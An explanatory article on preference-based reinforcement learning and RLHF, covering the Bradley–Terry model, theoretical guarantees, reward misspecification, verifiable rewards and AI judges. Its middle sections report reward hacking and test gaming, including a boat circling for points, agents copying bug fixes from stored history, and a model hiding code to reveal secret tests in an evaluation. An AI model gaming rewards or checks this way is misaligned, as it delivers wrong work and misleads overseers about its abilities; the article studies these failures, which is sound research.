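# Preference-based reinforcement learning: why it uses human feedback, and how its provable algorithms differ from practice

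## What is preference-based reinforcement learning?

Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) trains an artificial agent, such as a robot controller or a language model, using judgements of which of two behaviours is better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a formula that gives the agent's behaviour a numerical reward, and the agent learns by trial and error to earn a high reward. In PbRL, a judge, usually a person, instead compares two examples of behaviour and picks the better one, and the agent learns what to do from many such choices. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, describe this as a change from absolute to relative values, since the learner finds out which behaviour is better but not how good either one is.

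Preference-based algorithms in theory and in practice run versions of the same loop. Those with proofs of efficiency typically collect a new judgement in every round of learning, but methods used to train robots and language models, such as PEBBLE and InstructGPT, collect judgements in large batches or in occasional sessions.

### A robot with a cup of water

Suppose a wheeled robot has to carry a cup of water across a kitchen to a table. Its state at each moment consists of its position, its speed and the tilt of the cup. The robot then takes an action (drive forward, turn left, turn right or wait), which brings it to a new state. That new state may be partly random, since wheels slip. The policy is the rule that picks the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. If the robot gets ten steps per attempt, its horizon is ten. The sequence of states and actions in one whole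 attempt is a trajectory, and a short piece of it, such as the three steps around the corner of the fridge, is a segment.

A reward is a number assigned to a single step. Suppose the robot's owner assigns a reward of 3 to reaching the table and −1 to each step with a spill. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, so a run that reaches the table with one spill has a return of 2, and a run with two spills has a return of 1. (Many formulations also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, omitted here.) The value of a policy is its average return, and reinforcement learning aims to find a policy with the highest value. This setup is called a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

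In PbRL, the robot never sees the rewards of 3 and −1, and the owner may not be able to state them. The theory still assumes that the owner's choices depend on some such numbers, because without them "best policy" would have no definite meaning.

### The loop

The robot begins with a poor policy, often a random one, and records what it does. The learning program then picks two recorded segments and asks a judge which is better, a request called a query. It uses the answers so far to fit a reward model, a function that takes a state and an action and returns a number. The model is fitted so that the behaviour people preferred gets the higher total. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then improves the policy, using the reward model's numbers in place of the missing reward. The improved robot does new things, such as reaching the fridge when it used to get stuck by the door, and the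 program uses recordings of this new behaviour in further queries.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) presents this loop, which alternates between reward learning and policy training, as the field's generic algorithm. The algorithm does not specify how many times to repeat the loop. A program could ask the judge one question after every attempt, or collect ten thousand answers and run the loop once.

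Preference-based reinforcement learning also doesn't require a reward model. Wirth and colleagues distinguish methods that fit one from methods that adjust the policy directly to agree with the judgements, and from methods that learn only to predict which of two behaviours the judge would choose. A reward model is useful in practice because it can score behaviour that nobody has watched, so a few hundred judgements can guide training over millions of steps.

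### From judgements to numbers

To turn choices into numbers one needs an assumption about how judges answer. The usual one is a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For two behaviours A and B with returns R(A) and R(B), the probability that the judge prefers A is

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))).

This is the logistic function of the difference in return. It equals one half when the returns are equal and approaches 1 as A's return rises further above the other run's. For the run with one spill against the run with two, the returns are 2 and 1, so the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The judge therefore picks the run with two spills roughly a quarter of the time, perhaps because the extra spill was hard to see. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the model to the Elo ratings of chess, where the difference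 between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. A difference of 1 in return corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

Adding 10 to the reward of every step raises the return of each ten-step run by 100. The returns become 102 and 101, and the probability is still 0.73. Comparisons can determine differences in return but not its absolute level, so no number of them could distinguish the two reward functions. This doesn't affect the choice of policy when all runs have the same length, because adding the same constant to every return leaves the ranking unchanged. It does matter if the judge compares clips of different lengths, because a five-step clip would gain 50 and a three-step clip only 30. Not knowing the absolute level also rules out some familiar methods. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* that algorithms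 such as Q-learning, which estimate absolute values from observed rewards, generally cannot run on preferences alone.

The scale of the returns does affect the probability. If all returns doubled, the gap would be 2 and the probability 0.88, so under this model the judge's error rate sets the unit for measuring the gap.

Fitting runs the formula backwards. Among all the reward functions that the model can express, the program looks for the one that makes the recorded answers most probable, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. With N comparisons, and with Wᵢ for the winner and Lᵢ for the loser of comparison i, it maximises the product

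∏ 1 / (1 + exp(R(Lᵢ) − R(Wᵢ))), for i = 1 to N.

In the simplest case, a hundred judges compare one pair of runs, and 73 prefer the run with one spill. If p is the probability that a judge prefers that run, the likelihood of these answers is p⁷³(1 − p)²⁷, which is highest at p = 0.73. The difference in return that produces this p is ln(73/27), or about 1, so the fit recovers the true difference. The estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 0.23, and halving that error would take four hundred judges.

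If all hundred judges had agreed, the likelihood would keep rising as the estimated gap widened, so there would be no finite best estimate. More generally, comparing a very good behaviour with a very bad one reveals little about how far apart they are. The theoretical bounds include a factor called κ (kappa) to account for this loss of information.

The hundred judges compared whole runs, but the reward model must score single steps. It can infer these scores from runs that share most of their steps. If runs differ only at the fridge, and those that spill water there keep losing, the model must give the spill a lower score because nothing else distinguishes the runs. When runs differ in many places, a single comparison doesn't show which differences mattered, and only further comparisons can separate their effects. This is one reason Xu and colleagues consider PbRL much harder than comparing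 single actions.

The Bradley–Terry model unrealistically implies that people almost never make mistakes when the gap is large. At a gap of 5, it predicts an error rate under 1 per cent, but people occasionally press the wrong button however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 per cent chance that the judge answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 0.95.

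Some noise in a judge's preferences can help when comparing policies. Xu and colleagues give the example of one policy that earns 1 in a tenth of its runs and 0 in the rest, and another that earns 0.01 every time. The first policy has ten times the value (0.1 against 0.01), yet a judge who never errs prefers its run in only one comparison out of ten. With such a judge, policies can also beat one another in a cycle, so counting wins may not identify a best one. A Bradley–Terry judge, who errs more often when the rewards are close, barely distinguishes 0 from 0.01 but usually prefers a run that earns 1, so the first policy wins about 52 per cent of the time. If all the rewards are multiplied by 100, however, its share falls to 34 per cent, so the result depends on the scale of the rewards. Counting wins is therefore an unreliable way to compare the values of policies, which is a reason to estimate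 the returns first and average them afterwards.

### What a guarantee promises

Proofs about these algorithms come in two main forms. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee states that, after a given number of samples, the algorithm outputs a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible value with probability at least 1 − δ. For the kitchen robot, this could mean a policy within 0.1 of the best with 95 per cent confidence. The guarantee doesn't limit how much water the robot spills during training.

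Regret is the total value lost during learning by not following the best policy from the start. If V* is the value of the best policy and Vₜ is the value of the policy used in episode t, the regret after T episodes is the sum of V* − Vₜ over those episodes. A robot that never improves loses the same amount in each episode, so its regret grows in proportion to T. The usual aim is to prove a bound that grows more slowly than T. If total regret is at most 10√T, for example, the average loss per episode is at most 1 after a hundred episodes and at most 0.1 after ten thousand. Regret is the more natural measure when actions taken during learning have consequences, as they would for patients in a clinical trial.

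Novoseller and colleagues proved a regret result for PbRL, the earliest proof in the area that Xu and colleagues knew of. It was asymptotic, so it described what happens in the very long run, and Xu and colleagues objected that the time needed to get there might grow exponentially with the horizon. Their own paper gave PAC guarantees that hold after a finite number of samples.

PbRL uses two kinds of samples, steps in the environment and human judgements, and they take very different amounts of effort to collect. Suppose one algorithm needs a million simulated steps and 500 judgements, while another needs 100,000 steps and 50,000 judgements. At ten seconds per judgement, the first takes about 83 minutes of human time and the second about 139 hours. Someone who counted only steps would choose the second. Xu and colleagues therefore bound the number of steps separately from the number of judgements,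 which is called query complexity.

Their simplest result gives separate bounds on the number of comparisons and the number of steps. It assumes S states, A actions, a horizon of H steps, values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a simulator that can start the robot in any state. Under some conditions on the judge's preferences, the number of comparisons their method needs grows as H²SA/ε², up to a logarithmic factor, and the number of steps grows as H³SA/ε², where ε is the permitted error. The number of steps has an extra factor of H because the robot has to play out each behaviour, for up to H steps, before anyone can compare it with another. Halving ε quadruples both numbers, for the same reason that halving the standard error took four times as many judges. An algorithm that asks one question per episode needs as many answers as episodes, so a number that seems reasonable for episodes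 may be too many questions for people to answer.

### Where the method and its names come from

The theoretical side of the field descends from the dueling bandits problem, which Xu and colleagues describe as essentially PbRL with a single state. In *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (2009), Yue, Broder and colleagues studied a learner that repeatedly picks two options from a fixed set and receives a noisy signal of which is better. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, learning from preferences over sequences of actions began in 2011 with two groups working independently. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour and colleagues had a robot demonstrate a policy, an expert rank it against earlier ones, and the robot use the ranking to build a better candidate. In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, Cheng and colleagues learned to rank the actions available in each state. In *APRIL*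 (2012), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag chose demonstrations that would reduce the expert's work, and a couple of dozen rankings were enough for a competent policy on two small test problems. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli asked for comparisons of short clips that began in the same state, reasoning that these are easier to assess than whole solutions, though the expert in their experiments was a program. The same year, in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues extended the work of Cheng's group into a formal framework that allowed for pairs of trajectories that cannot be ranked. Christiano and colleagues brought the approach to deep neural networks in 2017, and it was later applied to language models.

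The name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came with language models. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, it at first meant the same thing as PbRL. Usage has never quite settled. Christiano and colleagues used the term PbRL, but later authors cite their paper as a founding work of RLHF. Kaufmann and colleagues treat RLHF as the broader category because it can also use corrections, numerical scores and comments in plain language, while PbRL uses only comparisons and rankings. PbRL is broader in another respect, because the judge need not be human. When people make the comparisons, especially when the agent is a language model, RLHF is the name most readers will know.

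## Why not write the reward function by hand?

For many tasks, a designer can write a good reward by hand. For others, the designer may have no formula for the goal, or the formula may depend on something the agent's sensors can't measure. Even when the designer has a formula and the agent has the right sensors, the agent may score highly by doing something the designer never wanted.

Christiano and colleagues give cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of goals with no obvious formula. The reward has to be calculated from what the robot's sensors record, such as the pixels of a camera image. Most people can tell a clean table from a dirty one, but they couldn't write a calculation that scores every clean table higher than every dirty one. The same is true of some movements, such as backflips. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) used *PEBBLE*, a method for training simulated robots on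 comparisons, to teach a one-legged hopper to do a backflip with 50 queries and no formula for the movement.

Other goals are easy to state but hard to measure. The owner of the kitchen robot can write "−1 for each step with a spill", but the robot then needs a way to detect water on the floor. Lee and colleagues note that researchers have installed accelerometers to detect whether a door has opened, thermal cameras to follow liquid as a robot pours it, and motion capture to track objects. A person can often judge the same things by watching a video.

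Even when success is easy to measure, it may be too rare to learn from. A robot that starts with random movements might never reach the table, so it would never receive the reward of 3. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, such as one for getting closer to the table. This is called reward shaping. It makes learning faster, but it also creates new ways to earn reward without completing the task.

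### Walking on one leg, racing in circles

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward a designer wrote and the behaviour the designer wanted. When an agent earns a high reward through unwanted behaviour, researchers call this reward exploitation or reward hacking.

The Walker is a simulated two-legged figure in the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of test tasks that each come with a reward. When Lee and colleagues trained the Walker on the suite's reward, it reached the maximum scores while walking on one leg. They then trained it on human judgements instead. After 200 queries, each a choice between two one-second clips, it walked on both legs.

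Walking on two legs could presumably have earned the same top score. The formula gave no extra reward for using the second leg, and the algorithm learned a gait that didn't use it. The human trainers wanted both legs used and could convey this by picking the better clip. But the trainers were the authors themselves, who knew which gait they were hoping for, and their evidence is a set of frames and videos of the two gaits. This single demonstration shows that comparisons can convey a requirement missing from a formula, but not how often they would.

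OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the course, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

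DeepMind (2020) explains the boat's behaviour as a failure of reward shaping. The points for targets were meant to help the agent towards the finish, but they changed which policy was best. Ng, Harada and Russell had worked out a safer kind of shaping in 1999. The designer gives every state a number, called its potential and written Φ, and the bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is the change in potential:

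bonus = Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

(With a discount factor γ, the first term becomes γΦ(s′).) Over a whole run the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the potential of the last state minus that of the first, so returning to the starting state earns no net bonus. If the kitchen robot's potential is minus its distance to the table in metres, it gains 1 for each metre it moves closer and loses 1 for each metre it moves away. If it lost nothing for moving away, it could collect points for ever by driving back and forth. If the designer also fixes the potential of the final state at zero, these bonuses leave the ranking of policies unchanged. But they can't repair a mistake in the original reward, so they wouldn't restore the Walker's missing leg.

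### Rewards that are nearly right

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied how often a slightly wrong reward leads to bad behaviour, which anecdotes like these can't show. They used four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They chose a "true" reward for each task and wrote nine faulty versions across the four. Some weighted a consideration wrongly, for example by penalising lane changes too little. Others replaced one quantity with a related one, such as average speed in place of commuting time. One measured speed only near a junction. The researchers trained agents on the faulty rewards and scored them on the true ones. The largest neural network was a hundred to ten thousand times the size of the smallest, depending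 on the task.

In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of those five, it fell suddenly, and the agents' behaviour changed qualitatively once the network passed a certain size.

One of the sudden changes happened where cars join a highway from a ramp. The true reward depended on commuting time, and the faulty one on average speed. Smaller networks let the car they controlled merge, which slowed the others a little. Larger networks stopped it on the ramp, which can raise the average speed. Suppose twenty cars all travel at 27 metres per second if the last one merges. If it stays on the ramp, the other nineteen can travel at 30, and the average rises to 28.5. The stopped car never finishes its commute, but its speed of zero is only one of the twenty averaged.

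A positive correlation between the written reward and the true goal doesn't rule out such errors. Pan and colleagues also measured this correlation, using 30 runs for each trained agent, and found that it was positive in most cases, including cases where the agent exploited the written reward. The correlation was higher early in training than later, so checking an early agent would have given more false reassurance.

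The count of five in nine should be read with some caution. Four faulty rewards did no harm, and in one Riverraid case, where the agent was rewarded for surviving without shooting, larger networks also got better game scores. The diabetes case is disputable. Its faulty reward measured the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, while its true reward measured the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin, which made treatment more expensive. A patient who puts health before money would call that an improvement, so whether the faulty reward did harm depends on what the researchers chose as the true goal.

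There is a mathematical reason to expect that a handwritten reward leaves some room for exploitation. Call a pair of rewards hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the first reward's value while lowering the second's. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves that when every policy is allowed, including those that choose actions at random, any two rewards that rank policies differently are hackable unless one of them is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training. When only a finite set of policies is possible, useful pairs that aren't hackable always exist. Even when a pair is hackable, training may not find the harmful change of policy, and in four of the cases that Pan and colleagues studied, it apparently didn't.

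### How experts write rewards

A designer who saw the Walker hopping could add a term for the second leg and retrain it. Most reward design seems to work like this. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports how researchers designed rewards for simulated cars in eight publications, based on correspondence with them. In all eight cases, they started with a weighted sum of terms, then adjusted the weights or changed the terms until the car drove acceptably. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

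Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, write reward functions for an hour. The task was a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's score was the number of steps, out of 200, on which it was not hungry. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and it became thirsty again with probability 0.1 on each step. The participants chose four rewards, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. They also chose the learning algorithm and its settings.

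Even here, 53 per cent submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least one placement of the food and water. The share of rewards that worked fell from 83 per cent when the two were in neighbouring corners to 47 per cent when they were in opposite corners.

One participant reasoned that having no needs was best (1), being only hungry was better than being only thirsty (0.3 against −0.35), and having both needs was worst (−1). The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink for ever, even though the ranking seems sensible. If the food is nine steps away, the longest distance in the smaller of the study's two grids, the agent earns 0.3 a step on the way there, or 2.7 if it arrives without getting thirsty. It can then eat for about ten steps before thirst returns, which earns roughly 10, but it loses about 9 walking back hungry and thirsty. The trip earns around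 4 over 28 steps, while drinking for 28 steps earns 8.4. The participant had judged each state on its own, but the algorithm added up the rewards over time. Booth and colleagues heard reasoning of this kind from 83 per cent of the participants, and only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards accumulate.

The participants didn't need to do any of this shaping. They could have used the true score as the reward, 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise, and every available algorithm could learn from it. All but one of them changed it anyway. The experiment is therefore evidence against tinkering with a reward when the exact goal is already measurable, but it is less clear evidence that people can't write rewards.

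A reward chosen by trial and error also depends on the algorithm used in the trials. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards for the grid task and ranked the rewards by the agents' true scores. Changing only the algorithm's discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8, produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.07 (1 would mean the same order, and 0 no relation). Among 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their submitted one with one of three standard algorithms. That figure probably overstates the problem in practice, since participants could choose their own algorithm and settings, and the researchers tested their rewards with others. The study also used a single grid world, and designers on real projects have more than an hour.

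Language models can now carry out the trial and error by writing a reward as a computer program, training an agent on it and revising the program. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared several such systems. Of 67 policies trained on tasks with a simulated humanoid, nine earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, but two of the paper's authors watched all nine and judged them unnatural. The researchers then wrote two simple programs by hand, one that made the humanoid hop facing backwards and one that made it rock in place, and these earned comparable rewards. The loophole was therefore in the benchmark's formula and did not depend on the learning algorithm. The study is small, and its only two raters were authors, but the program that rocks in place shows that the formula can reward a humanoid that isn't walking, without relying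 on their judgement.

People who judge a robot by video can miss excessive force, which is hard to see. In a simulated care task from the same work, a robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch scored well while at one point pressing on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Across the care tasks, the raters' judgements of whether the robot had done its job correlated only weakly with the benchmark's scores (0.36, against 0.78 for a set of simpler tasks such as pressing a button). A force sensor and a hand-written penalty would guard against this injury better than a person comparing clips.

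### When a program can check the answer

The strongest case for hand-written rewards comes from tasks where a program can test the result. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the program compares that answer with the model's. For a software repair, it runs a set of tests. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and it works well enough in mathematics and code that developers of language models use it widely. Christiano and colleagues had already observed in 2017 that reinforcement learning had succeeded at large scale mainly where the reward was well specified.

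Tasks with answers that a program can check have several advantages over walking or cleaning. Whether 391 is the product of 17 and 23 doesn't depend on anyone's taste, and checking takes so little computation that a program can do it millions of times. The answer is also most of what the user wants. Someone who needs an equation solved may not mind which method the model used, but someone who wants a robot to walk cares about the whole movement. A language model that already solves some of the problems also receives enough rewards to learn from, so nobody has to add the kind of intermediate bonuses that caused trouble in CoastRunners. The argument for asking people is much stronger for tasks with no answer key, such as writing a moving speech or a tactful letter.

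Even in mathematics and code, an incomplete check can reward wrong answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes an experiment where the checking program examines only the last part of each answer, so a correct answer and a fake with the right ending earn the same reward. The training method compares eight answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose two of the eight are correct, two are fakes and four fail. The four that pass earn 1 and the others earn 0, so the average is 0.5 and training reinforces the correct answers and the fakes equally. If all eight pass, none scores above the average, so training changes nothing, even if most of them are fakes.

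Software tests often have gaps of this kind. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports the results of running 873 recorded solutions from a programming model's training data. Of these, 19.4 per cent passed the tests even though the repaired program behaved differently from the real fix in a situation that the bug report described. These solutions may be honest mistakes, but a reward based on the tests would still reinforce them. Writing better tests is not easy. Of the additional tests that a language model wrote for the study, 61.9 per cent rejected the correct solution.

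A model can also pass a good test by copying an answer it finds. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes training in which models recovered the fix for a bug from the project's stored history, or copied the required code from leftover files. In an early run on one set of programming tasks, this happened in 12.33 per cent of all attempts and in 42.84 per cent of those that earned a reward. After the run had rewarded the copying, the developers removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files from tampering. They could make these repairs because they could see exactly what the models had copied.

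The same loopholes distort the measurement of finished models. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, published its attempt to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for example by hiding code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting it as success gives more than 270 hours. Leaving those attempts out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considers none of these figures robust, and adds that the amount of cheating may depend on how the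 instructions are worded. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR states that it made no changes to its conclusions as a result.)

Some tasks, such as answering medical questions, are harder to score than arithmetic but easier than tactful letters, because a grader can check the many parts of an answer against a list of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used language models as graders and compared their judgements with the majority vote of a reference panel. One grader agreed with the panel on 76 to 82 per cent of judgements, and the other on 92 per cent. Training against the weaker grader sharply raised the scores that grader gave, but the panel's scores for the same answers rose much less and then levelled off. Training against the stronger grader narrowed the gap but did not close it, and throughout training that grader newly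 marked some criteria as met that the panel judged unmet.

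## Why ask for comparisons, and must a person make them?

Someone who wants a robot to do a backflip, or a language model to write a tactful letter, can convey the goal by demonstrating the behaviour, scoring the agent's attempts, comparing two attempts, or writing down principles for telling good attempts from bad.

Demonstration is usually the hardest option for a person, who has to be able to do the task. The agent can then copy the demonstrations (imitation learning) or infer a reward that would explain them (inverse reinforcement learning). Christiano and colleagues point out that neither method applies directly when the behaviour is hard to demonstrate, as with a robot that has many joints and a nonhuman shape. Few people could steer a one-legged hopper through a backflip joint by joint. Demonstrating is easier in language, since most adults can write a letter, but the model then learns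 from letters that are only as good as their writers could make them. In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better, a question many people could answer without being able to write either poem.

A person can score a clip without being able to do the task, but they have to keep to one scale over hundreds of clips. A trainer who gives the hopper's first decent jump 9 out of 10 has little room to score better jumps higher. Christiano and colleagues report from experience, without measurements, that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially for simulated robots. This was their main reason for using comparisons.

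Comparing two attempts requires only the ability to recognise the better one. Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and the contractors took three to five seconds per query on average. They could also mark two clips as equally good. If they said they couldn't compare a pair, the program discarded it. The clips had to be long enough to follow. With single frames instead of clips, the researchers would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results.

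To write principles, a person must put into words what makes one attempt better, and someone must then apply those words to particular cases. Principles are often used alongside comparisons. For example, Christiano and colleagues asked people comparing clips of a simulated robot called Ant to prefer those in which it stood upright. The robot learned better from their answers than from those of a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward.

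Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) consider pairwise comparison a very limited way to give feedback in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. They build on work by Jeon and colleagues that treats each kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. A demonstration is a choice of one trajectory from all the possible ones, a score is a choice of one of ten numbers, and a comparison is a choice of one of two clips. A comparison therefore carries at most one bit of information, while a ten-point score can carry about 3.3 bits. The extra information is useful only if people can supply it reliably.

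### Comparisons against exact scores

Christiano and colleagues also tested comparisons against scores that contained no human error. A program with access to the true reward either picked the better of two clips or gave each clip's exact return, which the reward model learned to predict by minimising the squared error. On the simulated robots, comparisons worked much better, even though every comparison can be worked out from the exact returns. On the Atari games, the two methods often performed quite differently, but neither was consistently better.

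The researchers think the likely reason is that the size of the rewards varies a great deal in the robot tasks. Suppose three clips have returns of 1, 2 and 100. Predicting 95 for the third gives a squared error of 25, while swapping the first two gives a total squared error of only 2. Training on scores therefore concentrates on the large return, even if the agent is still at a stage where the difference between 1 and 2 matters. Training on comparisons penalizes the swap more. Under the Bradley–Terry model, swapping the first two raises the penalty on that pair from 0.31 to 1.31, while predicting 95 instead of 100 adds almost nothing to the penalty, because the third clip ranks far above the others either way.

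The Atari result fits this explanation. The researchers had clipped the Atari rewards, so the model effectively predicted only their sign, and scale was no longer a problem. They couldn't do the same for the robots, where the relative size of the rewards matters. But because a program produced all the labels, the test doesn't show how consistently people score. It supports using comparisons, but for a different reason than the researchers had for choosing them.

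Later evidence from language models is mostly about what developers do. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, reports that they commonly train on relative judgements and keep ratings as supplementary information. Some convert ratings into comparisons. The developers of the UltraFeedback dataset, for instance, paired the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

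One experiment favours scores over comparisons, though it changed more than the type of label. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) had a language model rate summaries from 1 to 10 during training and used the ratings directly as the reward. Human raters preferred the resulting summaries 60 per cent of the time to those of a system trained on comparisons made by a model of the same size. However, the comparison-based system learned from a separate reward model, fitted once to early responses, and removing that step may have helped more than the scores did. To measure harmlessness, the same researchers had people rate each response separately, because many responses were equally safe and people struggled to rank them.

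### What a comparison leaves out

The label "A is better" is the same whether A was slightly clearer or B was dangerous. Some interfaces ask how much better A is. Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that the developers still reduced the ratings to a binary choice to train the reward model. The Bradley–Terry model can estimate how much better one answer is from how often judges choose it, but this only works if people disagree more when the difference in quality is small. Nearly everyone prefers a letter without a spelling mistake to the same letter with one, so the model could estimate that difference to be as large as the one between safe and dangerous advice, on which judges also nearly all agree.

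A comparison also leaves out the judge's reasons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human comparisons. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspect that such answers arose partly because they had told the people labeling responses to reward humility about what the model knows. If a cautious answer wins because the question is hard, the label records only that it won. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that labelers could instead edit responses or criticize them in writing, which would preserve more of the reasoning but take more work to collect.

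Fitting one reward to many people's answers can also erase their disagreements. Suppose one person ranks three letters A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry fit gives all three letters the same reward, although nobody thinks they are equally good.

### Whose preferences does the model learn?

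Ouyang and colleagues found that the labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. A separate group, whose labels the researchers did not use for training, agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. Two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time.

An agreement rate alone doesn't reveal why people disagree. Suppose every pair has a better response, and each labeler independently picks it with probability p. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

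p² + (1 − p)².

This equals 0.726 when p is about 0.84, so each labeller would be wrong on roughly one pair in six. But the same rate would arise if everyone agreed on 45 per cent of pairs and split evenly on the other 55 per cent because they wanted different things. Collecting more labels for each pair would reveal the right answer in the first case, but in the second, most pairs would have no single right answer. We can't tell from InstructGPT's data which case is closer to the truth, because only one person labelled most of the comparisons, to save money.

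InstructGPT's reward models learned preferences that other labelers shared. The researchers divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the labelers they had learned from with 72.4 per cent accuracy and those of the left-out group with 69.6 per cent. But all the labelers were among about 40 contractors whom OpenAI had hired for the same project. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and OpenAI had chosen them partly because their judgments agreed with those of its researchers.

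Ouyang and colleagues say that they aligned their model to the preferences of a specific group, not to human values in general. That group includes the labelers, the researchers who wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases, and the OpenAI customers who supplied most of the prompts. Labelers couldn't see where a customer would use a response, so they sometimes had to guess what would be useful. The researchers also question whether a model should follow the average labeler. They suggest that when a text mainly affects a minority group, the preferences of labelers from that group might deserve more weight.

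### A language model as the judge

If choosing the better answer is easier than writing one, a language model may also be able to choose. Training on its choices is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). An early example, Constitutional AI (2022), had a model revise its own answers using principles written by people, then trained a reward model on a mixture of human and AI preferences. Because the preferences were mixed, its results couldn't show how AI labels compare with human ones.

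Lee, Phatale and colleagues made that comparison using Google's PaLM 2 models. To label a pair of summaries, they gave the largest model instructions, the original text and both summaries, and asked it to explain which was better. They then added its explanation to the prompt, asked for a choice of "1" or "2", and recorded the probability the model assigned to each number. The order of the summaries can affect the choice, so they repeated the process with the order reversed and averaged the results. If the model gave summary A a probability of 0.8 when A came first and 0.6 when it came second, the label would be 0.7. They trained a reward model on these labels and continued as in ordinary RLHF.

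The judge model agreed with human labels on 78 per cent of summary pairs. The researchers cite an estimate that human annotators agreed with one another on 73 to 77 per cent of the same dataset. The comparison favours the model, which was tested only on pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident. With its best instructions, the model agreed with people on 69 per cent of pairs for helpfulness and 72 per cent for harmlessness.

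Human raters then preferred the system trained on AI labels to the starting model 71 per cent of the time for summaries, against 73 per cent for the system trained on human labels. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63 and 64 per cent. When raters compared the two systems directly, neither had a statistically significant advantage. In the harmlessness task, they judged 88 per cent of the AI-trained system's responses harmless, against 76 per cent of the human-trained system's. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Combining both kinds of label in the way they tried gave no improvement over human labels alone.

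Even a poor judge was useful. The smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with people on only 62.7 per cent of summary pairs, but raters still preferred the system trained on its labels to the starting model 68 per cent of the time. Random errors weaken the training signal, but the better response still wins more often over many pairs. Systematic errors don't average out. If a judge favours long answers, training on more of its labels will teach the model more reliably to write long answers.

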